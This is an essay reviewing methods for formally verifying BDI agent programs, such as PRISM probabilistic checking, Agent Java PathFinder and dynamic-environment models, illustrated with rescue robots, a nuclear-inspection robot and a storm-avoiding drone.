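CAN-Verify can also repeat the check for several sets of initial beliefs. In another example, a robot has to clean and inspect a building with two floors. The first check starts the robot on the lower floor, which is dirty and uninspected, while the upper floor is already done. The second starts it on the upper floor. The robot completes its task on every run in both cases.

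This puts CAN-Verify between single-environment and all-environment verification. The result covers every starting point the user lists, but the list can easily be incomplete. The example lists two of the robot's 2^5 = 32 possible starting points, since the robot can start on either floor and each floor can be clean or dirty and inspected or uninspected. A user could list all 32, but each additional true-or-false belief doubles the number. However many starting points are listed, nothing in the environment changes by itself after the start.

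### Adding probabilities

So far each action has had a fixed outcome, but a real robot sometimes drops things. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) adds probabilities for the outcomes of actions and leaves the agent's choices open. The result is a Markov decision process, in which the agent has a set of options in each state, and each option leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. A strategy is a rule that picks an option in every state.

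The model checker can then calculate the highest probability of success that any strategy achieves. Let V(s) be this probability starting from state s. It is 1 if s is a success state and 0 if the agent can do nothing more and has not succeeded. For every other state,

V(s) = max over options a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that option a leads from s to s′, and the sum is over all possible next states. One way to solve this is to set V to 0 everywhere except in the success states and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the success probability under the worst strategy.

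The paper's example is a robot that has to wrap two products and move them into storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving a product each have a 10% chance of failure with the expensive wrapping and a 30% chance with the cheap wrapping. The highest probability that both products reach storage intact is 0.9^4 = 0.6561, because the best strategy uses the expensive wrapping and all four actions have to succeed. PRISM also produces this strategy, which is to wrap the more urgent product first, then wrap the other one, and then move them.

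The robot may do much worse than that figure if it makes its choices in some other way. Under the worst strategy the probability is 0, because the robot can miss the deadlines. If nobody knows how the robot will choose, only this minimum is guaranteed.

The minimum can be 0 even when every action works. In the same paper, a rover must do experiments at two sites. It can drive to the first site, switch tasks before doing the experiment there, drive to the second site, and switch back. CAN discards a plan after it fails, so the rover can eventually run out of plans. Another strategy completes both experiments with certainty.

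In 2025, Archibald and colleagues added uncertain beliefs. Each belief now has two numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger and holds its negation if the second is larger. If they are equal, it holds neither. New evidence adds to one of the numbers. The numbers are not probabilities, so evidence of 3 for and 1 against doesn't mean a 75% chance. Archibald and colleagues chose this approach partly because some uncertainty is hard to express as an exact probability, and partly because the usual probabilistic models of partial information take a lot of computation.

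One example is a submarine that has to find a pipeline, survey it and report back. The submarine starts with evidence of 3 for its thruster working and 1 against. A survey far above the seabed has a 90% chance of adding 3 for and a 10% chance of adding 7 against. The second outcome would reverse the belief that the thruster works and leave the submarine with no applicable plan for reporting.

The highest probability of completing the mission is 0.81. The highest probability that the submarine ends up believing that it has found the pipe, still has a working thruster and has sent the report is 0.73. The two differ because the program counts the mission as complete once it has tried to send the report, even though the best available attempt fails 10% of the time. An engineer who checked only for completion would overestimate how often the operators receive a report.

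These calculations cover every strategy, so they don't have the sampling error of a simulation. But they depend on the probabilities the designers put in. If the designers put in a 10% chance of thruster failure and the real chance is 20%, the result is wrong even if PRISM computes it correctly.

### Changes outside the model

The 2022 bigraph model assumes that the environment changes only when the agent changes it, which Archibald and colleagues call a self-static environment. In the model, a sensor on the retrieval drone can therefore fail only if the designers made the failure an effect of one of the drone's own actions. None of the 644 states covers a sensor that breaks for any other reason, although the program has a plan for that situation.

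The corrected sensing drone has the same problem. It finishes with the dust before it starts on the photographs, and the check proves that this always works. But if another program on board fills the storage while the drone is analysing the dust, the drone can't send back its results. It has no backup plan, so the mission fails. The proof is correct, but it covers only runs in which nothing except the drone's own actions uses the storage.

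## How can an agent be checked when its inputs may be anything?

The sensing drone's designers could extend their model to include the program that fills the storage, but the new proof would not cover anything else that might use the storage. The 2013 method of Fisher, Dennis and Webster, and of Dennis and colleagues, avoids this problem by leaving the surroundings out of the model and having the model checker try every combination of percepts, even physically impossible ones.

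### Separating decisions from controls

This approach suits machines built in layers, such as many robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. A control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and fuel pressure, while an agent makes the high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself. The agent steps in only when the destination changes or something goes wrong, much as a human pilot would.

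An older approach puts both layers into a single model, a hybrid automaton. Each state has its own equations for the continuous quantities, and the model checker must work out which values those quantities can reach before the system moves to another state. Those values depend on what happened in the previous state, so engineers can't easily check one part of the model alone. Dennis and colleagues add that these model checkers work poorly for complicated decisions.

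Their own method has three steps:

1. Engineers write the agent's program and list every percept and message it can receive.
2. A model checker explores the agent's behaviour in an environment that may supply any combination of these inputs, and establishes some property of the agent.
3. If the engineers know something about the real environment, they write it down as a logical formula and combine it with the result of step 2 to derive further properties.

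Changing the program means repeating the model checking. If the engineers only learn more about the environment, they can keep the result of step 2 and redo the deduction.

The environment in step 2 is unrestricted. With n true-or-false percepts, there are 2^n possible combinations each round and 2^(nk) possible sequences over k rounds. Three percepts and ten rounds give about a billion sequences, although many of them lead to the same states. The environment has no memory and no physics, so it can report an obstacle, then no obstacle, then an obstacle again, while the vehicle stands still.

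In their satellite example, Dennis and colleagues let the percepts change only when the agent acts. They justify this with the simplifying assumption that actions take time but reasoning does not. The check therefore doesn't cover cases where percepts change while the agent is still choosing a plan.

### Checking the program that will run

Bordini and colleagues translated agents into the language of an existing model checker, so their results depend on whether the translation behaves like the original. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the program that will control the machine. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents. Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues presented it in 2012 as the first system of its kind.

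Most BDI languages run on Java, and AJPF makes use of this. A Java program normally runs inside another program, the Java virtual machine. Java PathFinder is a virtual machine that can save a program's state and return to it later to try a different continuation. It runs the interpreter for the agent language, which in turn runs the agent.

The engineers also write a verification environment, a piece of Java code that draws a random true or false for each percept. In an ordinary execution, each draw would produce one value. AJPF treats it as a fork:

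1. It saves the state of the whole system at the draw.
2. It continues with "true" until there is nothing new to explore.
3. It returns to the saved state and continues with "false".

For the vehicle agent, two random draws, one for "obstacle" and one for "path", produce all four combinations. AJPF checks all the resulting executions with a Büchi automaton, so chance does not affect the result.

Verification happens before the agent is deployed, so it doesn't slow the agent down, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* points out. But the verification environment replaces the code that normally turns sensor readings into percepts, so AJPF can't detect mistakes in that code, such as reporting "no obstacle" when there is one.

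### What a property can refer to

AJPF's property language combines □ and ♢ with five operators that refer to the agent's internal state or its percepts. Dennis and colleagues define them as follows.

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and it has selected a plan for achieving f |
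| A f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
| P f | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

An agent can have a goal without an intention, for example when none of its plans applies. The statement f has to be simple, such as "found". The language also cannot express "for every square", so a property about a whole grid has to list each square.

### The search-and-rescue robot

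Dennis and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a grid with one person in it, and the robot can detect the person only from the same square. The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. In plain language, the main part of its program is:

```
not in any square yet:           go to an unchecked square
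person detected here:            add the belief "found"
nobody here, squares unchecked:  mark this square empty,
                                 go to an unchecked square
nobody here, none unchecked:     mark this square empty
all squares marked empty:        add the belief "can leave"
```

Once the robot believes "found", it sends the person's position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.

The first property is that the robot doesn't give up early:

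(1) □(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

If the robot believes it can leave, it also believes it has found the person or that the area is empty. Only its sensors can lead it to believe that it sees a person, so without any percepts the check would cover only searches in which it never detects anyone. Whenever the agent asks for percepts, the verification environment randomly supplies or withholds the percept "human".

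In a simplified example on a 3 × 3 grid, the robot takes one reading per square and stops searching at the first report of a person. AJPF then has to cover ten possible searches, because the first report can come in any of the nine squares or not at all. In nine of them, the robot comes to believe "found". In the tenth, it marks all nine squares empty and so believes that the area is empty. It never believes that it can leave before it has formed one of these beliefs, so property (1) holds in all ten searches.

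AJPF proved this property automatically, along with a second one:

(2) (□¬B human) → (♢B at(0,0) ∧ ♢B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ♢B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes that it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares there is a time when it believes it is there. (Where Dennis and colleagues write out the nine squares, their formula has □ around the whole implication. That would require the robot to visit every square again whenever it sees nobody, which this program does not do. It is probably a misprint, because their explanation in words matches the version here.)

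### From the robot's beliefs to the building

Properties (1) and (2) are about what the robot believes. A rescue team would want to know whether it finds the person, and for that Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Correct sensors:** the robot believes it sees a person if and only if it is in the same square as the person.
- **Correct movement:** the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is really there.
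- **Stationary person:** the person stays in the same square throughout.

If all three hold at all times, the robot eventually finds the person, meaning that it is in the person's square and believes it sees them. The proof has two cases. Let h be the person's square.

**At some point, the robot believes it sees the person.** By the assumption about sensors, the robot is then in the same square as the person, so it has found them.

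**Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person.** By property (2), it eventually believes it is in h. By the assumption about movement, it really is in h, and so is the person. Correct sensors would then make the robot believe it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition, so this case is impossible.

This proof is short enough to do by hand, but Dennis and colleagues also used an automatic theorem prover to confirm it for the 3 × 3 grid.

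The assumption about movement is stronger than it looks, because the program adds the belief that the robot is in the next square just before it issues the command to move there. Property (2) would therefore hold even if the wheels were jammed, since the robot would still record nine visits. Read literally, the assumption is also false during every move, when the robot believes it is in a square it hasn't reached yet. It holds only if we treat each move as instantaneous.

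If the person can move, the theorem fails. Suppose the robot checks eight squares while the person is in the ninth. As the robot enters the ninth, the person crawls into the first. The robot detects nobody, marks the last square empty and leaves. Its sensors and wheels work perfectly, and both (1) and (2) hold on this run, but the person is still in the building.

Engineers could instead have put the stationary person into the Java environment. AJPF would then have reported that the robot always finds the person, and readers would have had to inspect the code to learn that the person never moves. Dennis and colleagues therefore prefer to state such assumptions as formulas. A rescue team can judge whether the three assumptions are plausible for a particular building.

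### Two robots working together

The same kind of deduction works for several agents. In the rescue example, Dennis and colleagues check each robot separately, with messages from the other robot as additional unrestricted inputs. They establish two results:

- If the searching robot believes it has found the person, it eventually believes it has sent the position to the lifting robot.
- If the lifting robot receives that message, it eventually believes the person is free.

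If every message arrives, the two results together show that whenever the searching robot believes it has found the person, the lifting robot eventually believes the person is free. The model checker never has to explore the two robots' combined states, which could far outnumber the states of either robot alone.

The second result depends on how the lifting robot decides that the rubble is gone. In one version of the program, it keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. An unrestricted environment may never send this report, so AJPF can't prove that the robot will ever believe the person is free. It can still prove a weaker property:

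B human(X,Y) → ♢(I free_human ∨ B free_human)

If the lifting robot believes there is a person at position (X,Y), it eventually either intends to free the person or believes the person is free. To recover the stronger result, Dennis and colleagues assume that whenever the robot intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. This seems to me the least convincing assumption in the example, because a large enough slab would make it false.

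### Why check choices and not outcomes?

One practical reason to check the agent's choices is that nobody has an exact model of the real world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also argue that we judge people by their choices. We regard someone as acting safely if they have considered the information available to them and competently made the safest choice they can. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, engineers can check whether the program will try to do the same.

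Their third argument is about the difference between deliberate and accidental danger. If a robot drives into someone, it matters whether it had no belief that a person was there or had that belief and drove on anyway. The first case points to a fault in its information, and the second to a fault in its decision-making. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider the second kind the most important to rule out. They express the requirement as a formula:

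B(φ → ♢bad) → ¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it doesn't intend φ.

AJPF can't check this formula because its B operator accepts only simple statements, and this one contains ♢. Engineers instead have to name particular dangers and write a property for each, as with "obstacle" in the vehicle agent. But an agent with no belief about gas leaks can't knowingly drive into one, so it satisfies any requirement never to do so knowingly. Removing a percept can therefore make an agent both easier to verify and more dangerous.

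A sensible choice based on a false belief can still hurt someone. If the rescue robot's sensors miss someone, the robot can leave that person behind without violating property (1). Fisher, Dennis and Webster don't call such a system incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

I think this verdict is reasonable for the decision-making program but not for the whole robot, which the person under the rubble depends on. The fuller reply, that the accuracy of the beliefs needs a separate analysis, is more convincing. That analysis may involve continuous quantities and uncertainty, which call for other methods. Similarly, pilots have to pass eyesight tests as well as flying tests.

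The rescue theorem shows how the two analyses could fit together. The robot can fail to find the person only if at least one of the three assumptions is false, so

P(not found) ≤ P(sensors wrong) + P(movement wrong) + P(person moves)

where each probability on the right is the chance that the assumption fails at any time during the search. Suppose tests put these chances at 5%, 1% and 2%. (The figures are invented.) The robot then fails to find the person in at most 8% of searches. The three probabilities have to come from trials, with all the problems of sample size and realism that affect simulation. Dennis and colleagues likewise suggest that engineers may need to combine model checking with probabilistic results to estimate how reliable an agent is.

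### A robot in a nuclear store

The method is still in use, though it doesn't seem to be common. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven case studies from a 2024 workshop on autonomous systems and lists program model checking for only one, a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. Its developers also use simulation and runtime verification, which monitors the system while it operates.

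Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, describe a robot of this kind in detail. Ordinary navigation software, which nobody has verified, drives it around. A separate agent written in Gwendolen watches for obstacles and can stop the robot. The agent therefore has a much smaller job than in the 2013 examples, where it made all the high-level decisions. It has a single plan:

```
event:    new belief "too_close"
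context:  none
body:     send the stop command, add the belief "stopped"
```

The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The property that AJPF checked is

□(B too_close → ♢B stopped)

and AJPF found that it holds. The property is weaker than the requirement in two ways. It replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because AJPF can't express deadlines. It also concerns the belief "stopped", which the plan adds as soon as the agent has sent the command. The property would hold even if the robot kept rolling.

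The choice of percepts matters here too. The paper's shortened listing of the verification environment supplies only "stopped" at random, not "too_close". If the complete code did the same, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would hold trivially. With "too_close" included, the property should still hold, because the only plan always applies. Readers can confirm this from the three lines above, so the proof adds little for this agent. It would be more useful for an agent with many safety rules that might conflict.

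Benjumea and colleagues use other methods to check whether the stop command has any effect. The command goes to a small program between the navigation software and the motors. This program should pass on the software's speed commands until it receives a request to stop, and then replace them with a speed of zero. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that the program's logic does this. The real program is written in Python, so the proof covers a separately written model and not the code that runs.

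They also tested the whole system, first in a simulated nuclear store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the navigation software often drove the robot so close to walls and other objects that the agent had to stop it. Adjusting the software's settings did not fully solve the problem. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

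These tests serve the same purpose for the nuclear robot as the assumptions about sensors and movement did for the rescue robot, but they cover only the situations the researchers tried. Benjumea and colleagues point out that even a robot that always stops may not be safe, because it can stop next to something hazardous.

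## How can changes in the environment be built into the check?

With the 2013 method, engineers leave the environment out of the model and add what they know about it afterwards. Archibald and colleagues' 2022 paper on dynamic environments includes the environment in the model. The designer lists the possible changes, and the model checker explores every order in which they could happen. The paper's example is a drone that patrols an area, flies home once it has found something, and should park if a storm comes. Whether it does this correctly depends on exactly when the storm begins.

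### What the designer declares

An environment state, written Θ, is a snapshot of the outside world in the agent's own vocabulary. It contains sensor statements, such as "harsh_weather" or its negation, and external events, which are tasks that someone has just requested. As in the 2013 method, separate software has to turn sensor readings into these statements. A state can't contain both a statement and its negation. (The paper calls this the law of the excluded middle, but it is the law of non-contradiction.)

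The designer supplies a starting state Θ₀ and a function δ, which lists the states that may follow each state. For example, suppose the weather is fine and a delivery request could arrive at any time. δ then lists four possible next states:

- fine weather, no request;
- fine weather, a delivery request;
- harsh weather, no request;
- harsh weather, a delivery request.

δ gives no probabilities, so a freak storm counts as much as an ordinary afternoon. It also has to cover whatever other agents do, since they are part of the environment. When Archibald and colleagues write of "all possible environments", they mean every sequence of changes that δ permits.

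### One cycle of the agent

The model does not track elapsed time. δ describes the net change in the environment over one cycle of the agent's reasoning, however long that cycle takes. Archibald and colleagues chose this because designers can rarely predict how long a cycle will take on the real hardware, and because it keeps the number of states down. As a result, the model does not capture a gust of wind that starts and stops within one cycle.

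In the rules below, B is the agent's beliefs, Γ is its set of intentions, and Eᵉ is its list of waiting external events (not the class of environments E from earlier). Xu's slides divide the cycle into four phases.

**1. Environment update.** Θ changes to one of the states in δ(Θ). The model checker follows all of them.

**2. Perception.**

[⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ⟩, Θ] ⇒ [⟨Eᵉ, Θ, Γ⟩, Θ \ {e | e ∈ Θ}]

The rule replaces all the agent's beliefs with the environment state. It also deletes new events from the environment so that the agent doesn't accept the same request twice.

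**3. One step of the agent.** Four rules are available, and if several apply, the model checker tries each.

- *Note a request.* If e ∈ B, then [⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ⟩, Θ] ⇒ [⟨Eᵉ ∪ {e}, B \ {e}, Γ⟩, Θ]. The agent moves a new event from its beliefs to its waiting list.
- *Adopt it.* If e ∈ Eᵉ, then ⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ⟩ ⇒ ⟨Eᵉ \ {e}, B, Γ ∪ {e}⟩. The agent turns a waiting event into an intention.
- *Advance an intention.* If P ∈ Γ and ⟨B, P⟩ → ⟨B′, P′⟩, then ⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ⟩ ⇒ ⟨Eᵉ, B′, (Γ \ {P}) ∪ {P′}⟩. The agent carries out one step of one intention.
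- *Drop an intention.* If P ∈ Γ and P has no possible next step, then ⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ⟩ ⇒ ⟨Eᵉ, B, Γ \ {P}⟩. The agent discards an intention that has finished or is stuck.

The last three come from CAN, the agent language of the group's earlier bigraph model. They are shown as in CAN, without the Θ that the new framework adds to both sides.

**4. Action.** If the step in phase 3 is an action with precondition ψ, and ψ follows from B, then

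[⟨B, act⟩, Θ] → [⟨B, nil⟩, (Θ \ φ⁻) ∪ φ⁺]

Here φ⁻ is the set of statements the action removes, φ⁺ is the set it adds, and nil means that nothing is left to do. (The paper counts three phases, because it treats an action as one kind of agent step.)

The main change to CAN itself is to its action rule. In the original language, an action changes the agent's beliefs directly, so the agent assumes that the action worked. In the new version, an action changes the environment, and the agent learns the result when it next perceives. If a person closes a door that a robot has just opened, the robot never believes that the door is open. The rescue robot in the 2013 example, by contrast, recorded its arrival in a square before it had moved.

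The framework of Archibald and colleagues assumes perfect perception and does not yet support agents that see only part of their environment. Because Θ replaces every belief in each cycle, an agent can't store its own information from one cycle to the next. For example, a rescue robot's list of empty squares would have to be part of the environment.

If the rules are read literally, the agent can also lose a request. When two requests arrive together, the agent perceives both but can move only one to its waiting list in that cycle. At the next perception, Θ replaces the agent's beliefs and no longer contains the other request. The program that implements the rules may handle this differently. The drone example would not reveal the problem because it has only one request.

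### From rules to a model checker

Archibald and colleagues add the environment and the new cycle to their bigraph encoding of CAN. They again use BigraphER to build the states and PRISM to check the properties. Exploration of a run ends when the agent has no events or intentions left.

In the properties, E means "there is a run on which", A means "on every run", F means "eventually" (written ♢ in earlier formulas) and X means "in the next state". To connect these formulas to the model, BigraphER labels each state that contains a given pattern, such as "harsh_weather" among the agent's beliefs.

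### A drone that should not fly home in a storm

The drone's program has five plans. They are shown here with the paper's names but with the conditions spelled out:

```
e_patrol_init:  goal(detection, e_patrol_task, false); return
e_patrol_task:  goal(harsh_weather, e_patrol, false); e_pause
e_patrol:       patrol
e_pause:        if harsh_weather and not parked:
                    activate_parking; wait
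e_pause:        if harsh_weather and parked:
                    wait
```

The expression goal(s, p, f) means "keep doing p until s is true, and give up if f is true". With f set to "false", the drone never gives up. The outer goal keeps the drone on its mission until it detects an object, and the drone then returns to base. The inner goal has a storm as its success condition, so the drone patrols until a storm comes and then pauses.

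At the start the weather is fine, there is no object to detect, and the request to patrol has arrived. δ permits these changes:

| Situation | What may happen next |
|---|---|
| no object, fine weather | nothing, an object appears, a storm begins, or both |
| no object, storm | nothing, or an object appears |
| object, fine weather | nothing, or a storm begins |
| object, storm | nothing |
| storm, and the drone has waited | the storm ends |

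The last row overlaps with two others and presumably takes priority, because the paper says that harsh weather always improves after some time.

The main property is that the drone never returns to base in harsh weather. With φ₁ for "the drone believes the weather is harsh" and φ₂ for "the drone believes it has returned", the formula is

¬E[F(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ ∧ XXφ₂)]

No run may contain a state in which the drone believes the weather is harsh and has not returned, but two states later believes it has returned. The formula needs two X operators because the drone takes one step to act and another to perceive the result.

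PRISM found that this property fails. Archibald and colleagues traced the failure to two faults.

**The drone stops parking when it detects an object.** A storm begins, so the drone starts to park. An object appears before the drone has finished waiting. In CAN, a goal ends as soon as its success condition s is true, even if its program P is unfinished (if B ⊨ s, then ⟨B, goal(s, P, f)⟩ → ⟨B, nil⟩). The outer goal's success condition is "detection", so that goal ends and the drone abandons the unfinished parking. The next instruction is "return", so the drone flies home through the storm.

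**The drone doesn't check the weather again before leaving.** It detects an object in fine weather, which completes the outer goal. A storm begins before the drone carries out the next instruction. The program doesn't make "return" depend on the weather, so the drone flies home anyway.

Archibald and colleagues correct the first fault by changing the outer goal's success condition to "detection and no harsh weather". They correct the other by replacing the instruction "return" with a goal of the same form as the patrol goal, so that the drone tries to return, pauses if a storm comes, and then tries again. The property holds for the corrected program.

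| | Original program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Never returns in harsh weather | fails | holds |
| The mission always ends | fails | fails |
| A requested task reaches the waiting list | holds | holds |
| The drone takes up a waiting task | holds | holds |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Transitions | 242 | 373 |
| Time to build the model | 54 seconds | 129 seconds |

The mission can go on forever in both versions. The drone may patrol indefinitely because no object ever appears, or a new storm may begin every time the drone is about to patrol or return. Neither is a fault in the program, because the environment causes both. Proving that the mission ends would require assuming more about the environment, for example that an object eventually appears and that the weather eventually stays fine for long enough.

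The two results about tasks are weaker than they look. The paper describes the property about requests as applying "whenever" one arrives, but the printed formulas, A[φ₄ ⟹ Fφ₅] and A[φ₅ ⟹ Fφ₆], contain no "always", so strictly they concern only the first state. Here φ₄ means that the request is in the environment, φ₅ that it is on the waiting list, and φ₆ that the waiting list is empty. The waiting list is empty in the first state, so the second formula would be true whatever the drone did. A reader can confirm from the rules that both properties also hold with "always" added, because there is only one request, it arrives at the start, and the drone has nothing else to do.

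### What a fixed environment would have missed

This drone has one task, and at most one plan applies at any moment, so it has exactly one run in any fixed environment. Exhaustively checking one environment would therefore find no more than a single simulation would. All the branching in the 167 states comes from the weather and the object.

Whether such a check finds a fault depends on the environment the engineer picks. The original program passes if the weather stays fine all day. It also passes if a storm comes, the drone parks and waits, and an object appears only after the storm has ended. This second test misses the fault even though the drone encounters both the storm and the object and uses its parking plan. The missing weather check is exposed only if the storm begins between two consecutive steps of the program.

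Random simulation could easily miss such a rare coincidence. The group's earlier bigraph model couldn't have found either fault, because in that model a storm could only happen as an effect of one of the drone's own actions.

Under every sequence of storms and detections that δ permits, the drone running the corrected program never sets out for home while it believes the weather is harsh. No single test could guarantee this. But the guarantee doesn't cover storms that start during the flight home, because the model treats that flight as one action that finishes immediately. On a real drone, the flight might last twenty minutes and the gap between detecting an object and leaving only a fraction of a second, so a storm is more likely to start during the flight.

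δ leaves out other possibilities too. An object never disappears once it is there, although a missing person might walk away. A storm never ends before the drone has waited, and it always ends once the drone has. The paper's text also mentions a low battery as a reason to pause, but neither the printed program nor δ contains a battery, so the check covers no run in which it runs low.

### How much of this was new?

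Archibald and colleagues say that earlier work on verifying BDI agents examines only a subset of environments, because it doesn't specify how an environment moves from one state to the next. In the published paper, they direct this criticism at the 2012 paper on Agent Java PathFinder and at later work by Jensen, who used a proof assistant. In an earlier draft, they directed it at Bordini and colleagues' translation of AgentSpeak for the Spin model checker.

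The criticism is reasonable for the Spin translation, where the proof covers only the environment the user writes. It is much less convincing for Agent Java PathFinder, which Dennis and colleagues used in 2013 to check agents against every combination of percepts. Neither version of the 2022 paper cites this work.

For the same percepts, the 2013 method can cover more than the drone example does, because an unrestricted environment includes objects that disappear and storms that end before the drone has waited. If a storm ends just before the drone chooses a pause plan, neither pause plan applies, since both require harsh weather. Under CAN's rules, the outer goal should then restart the patrol, so this is probably harmless, but the published check doesn't show that it is because δ excludes the situation.

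External events do not clearly distinguish the two methods either. The 2013 method already treated messages from other agents as unrestricted inputs. Archibald and colleagues include requests for new tasks in their definition of an environment, but in their example no new request arrives after the start.

The agent language matters because CAN lets a goal end as soon as its success condition is true, and the interrupted parking depends on this feature. Archibald and colleagues also check the language's definition, including every choice it permits, whereas Agent Java PathFinder checks a particular interpreter. That advantage has no effect for this drone, because there is only one option at each step of its program.

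The timing of changes matters more. In the satellite example of Dennis and colleagues, percepts change only when the agent acts. Suppose an engineer uses that timing for the drone after making the first correction, which lets the outer goal end only in fine weather. An object appears after a patrol action, the goal ends, and the drone's next action is to return. The drone takes no action between the goal ending and the return, so a storm can't begin then and the check passes. If percepts can also change before every reasoning step, a storm can begin in that gap, and the model checker finds the remaining fault.

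This isn't a fundamental limit of the older tool, because engineers write its environments in Java and could make percepts change more often. Archibald and colleagues added a definition in which the rules of the language fix when the environment may change, when the agent finds out and where the effects of its actions go. Checking an agent against many environments was not new in 2022, but I think this formal account of change was a real contribution.

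Where to put the assumptions is also a trade-off. Dennis and colleagues prefer to write them as separate formulas, so that engineers can revise them without repeating the model checking. Assumptions in δ are part of the model, so changing them means rebuilding it. But the drone's δ fits into five lines, which a meteorologist could criticise more easily than assumptions written in Java code.

### What remained to be implemented

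At the end of the slides, Xu lists three kinds of environment update beside the note "yet to be implemented":

1. ordinary changes, such as a statement going from true to false;
2. requests for new events;
3. commands that change the status of an event.

The note can hardly apply to ordinary changes, because the drone example depends on them. The paper's definitions include requests for new events, but the example never uses one after the start. The paper has no rule for changing the status of an event, which presumably means an action such as suspending or cancelling a task. The framework therefore doesn't cover an operator calling off a delivery halfway through.

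Later publications don't seem to have filled these gaps. In their 2023 paper on CAN-Verify, Xu and colleagues cite the work on dynamic environments as separate research, and their tool varies only the agent's initial beliefs. Their 2025 version works the same way. They plan to add probabilities, strategies and uncertain beliefs, but not environments that change.

The 2022 paper lists uncertain environments as future work, for example to calculate the probability that an agent completes a task in adversarial conditions. The group's probabilistic models, starting in 2021, assign probabilities to the outcomes of the agent's own actions, not to changes in the environment. In the 2025 submarine model, Archibald and colleagues went back to letting actions change the agent's beliefs directly, as in the original CAN. In this model, a thruster can fail as a result of the submarine carrying out a survey,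 but not while it is reporting.

*BibTeX*, a list of Xu's publications, contains no later title about dynamic environments. Researchr's profile page, *Mengwei Xu*, lists a 2026 paper on encoding the syntax of BDI languages in Event-B, a different formal method. Titles alone can't rule out a follow-up under another name, but the 2022 drone example still appears to be the framework's main published test.

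## When does one unrestricted environment stand for all environments?

The 2013 method and the 2022 framework both give results about many environments, but in each the model checker explores a single model that allows any percepts at every step. Extending the results from that model to every environment requires a proof. The proof is a few lines long and works for most of the properties engineers check, but not for requirements about what an agent could still do.

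### The proof

Let U be the unrestricted environment and E any class of environments that use the same percepts. The proof needs one condition:

Runs(A, e) ⊆ Runs(A, U) for every e in E

This means that every run the agent could produce in any of these environments is also a possible run in U.

**Claim:** if φ holds on every run in U, then φ holds on every run in every e in E.

**Proof.** Let e be any element of E and r any run in Runs(A, e). By the condition, r is also in Runs(A, U). Since φ holds on every run in Runs(A, U), r ⊨ φ.

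The condition is true because the agent gets information from outside only through its percepts. At each step, U can supply the same combination of percepts as e. When it does, the agent has the same options as in e and can take the same step. Repeating this for every step reproduces r.

Percepts in U must also change at the same times as they can in the environments it stands for. If percepts in U change only when the agent acts, as in the 2013 satellite model, verifying the agent in U doesn't cover environments where percepts change between two reasoning steps.

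Every run in the unrestricted environment U also occurs in some environment that supplies exactly the percepts of that run. If the set of environments E covers every possible sequence of percepts, any failure in U is therefore a failure in E, and checking U gives the exact answer. If E is smaller, an agent that passes in U still passes in every environment in E, but an agent that fails in U may pass in all of them as well.

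In *Module Checking* (1996), Kupferman and Vardi proved the general result for properties of every run. Such a property can contain the operator E ("there is a run on which") if a negation reverses it. The drone's main property had the form ¬E[F(…)], "there is no run on which the drone returns in a storm". This is equivalent to saying that on every run the drone never returns in a storm, so the proof applies.

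### Requirements about what is still possible

An operator may want the drone to be able to return to base at any time. The formula for this requirement is AG EF returned, where G means "always". It is true when, from every state the drone can reach, at least one continuation takes it back to base.

The drone flies home only after it detects an object. In U, an object may appear in fine weather at any time, so some continuation always leads home and the requirement holds. In an environment without objects, the drone patrols forever and the requirement fails. The proof fails because EF requires a suitable run to exist, and replacing U with a particular environment can remove that run.

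Kupferman and Vardi illustrate the problem with two drinks machines that repeatedly boil water and then serve coffee or tea. One machine picks the drink itself, while the other lets the customer choose. Suppose we require that it always be possible for the machine to eventually serve tea. The first machine meets this requirement, but the second doesn't, because every customer might want coffee. An ordinary model checker finds that both machines meet it, because it doesn't distinguish the machine's choices from the customers'.

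### Module checking

Their solution, module checking, divides the states into those where the system makes the next choice and those where the environment does. The possible runs form a tree that branches at every choice. At each of its own choices, an environment can cut off any of the branches as long as it leaves at least one. An environment can now leave some choices open, as when a customer who likes both drinks cuts off neither. A system passes only if the property holds in every tree that can result from these cuts.

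There may be infinitely many of these trees, so the algorithm checks them together using two automata. One accepts all the trees an environment can produce, and the other accepts all the trees that violate the property. If no tree is accepted by both, the system passes.

There is a simpler method for "it is always possible to reach a goal". Call a state good if at least one of the following is true:

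- the goal holds there;
- the system chooses next, and at least one next state is good;
- the environment chooses next, and every next state is good.

The algorithm starts with the states where the goal holds and adds good states until it finds no more. In the second drinks machine, the tea state is good. The state where the customer chooses is not, because the choice can also lead to coffee, and from coffee the machine only returns to boiling water and the same choice. Tea is therefore the only good state. The requirement holds only if every reachable state is good, so it fails. If the machine chose the drink, every state would be good.

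The table compares how much computation ordinary model checking and module checking require. LTL is a linear-time logic whose formulas describe single runs with operators such as □ and ♢. CTL is a branching-time logic in which every operator such as F or G must directly follow A or E. CTL* allows these operators in any combination.

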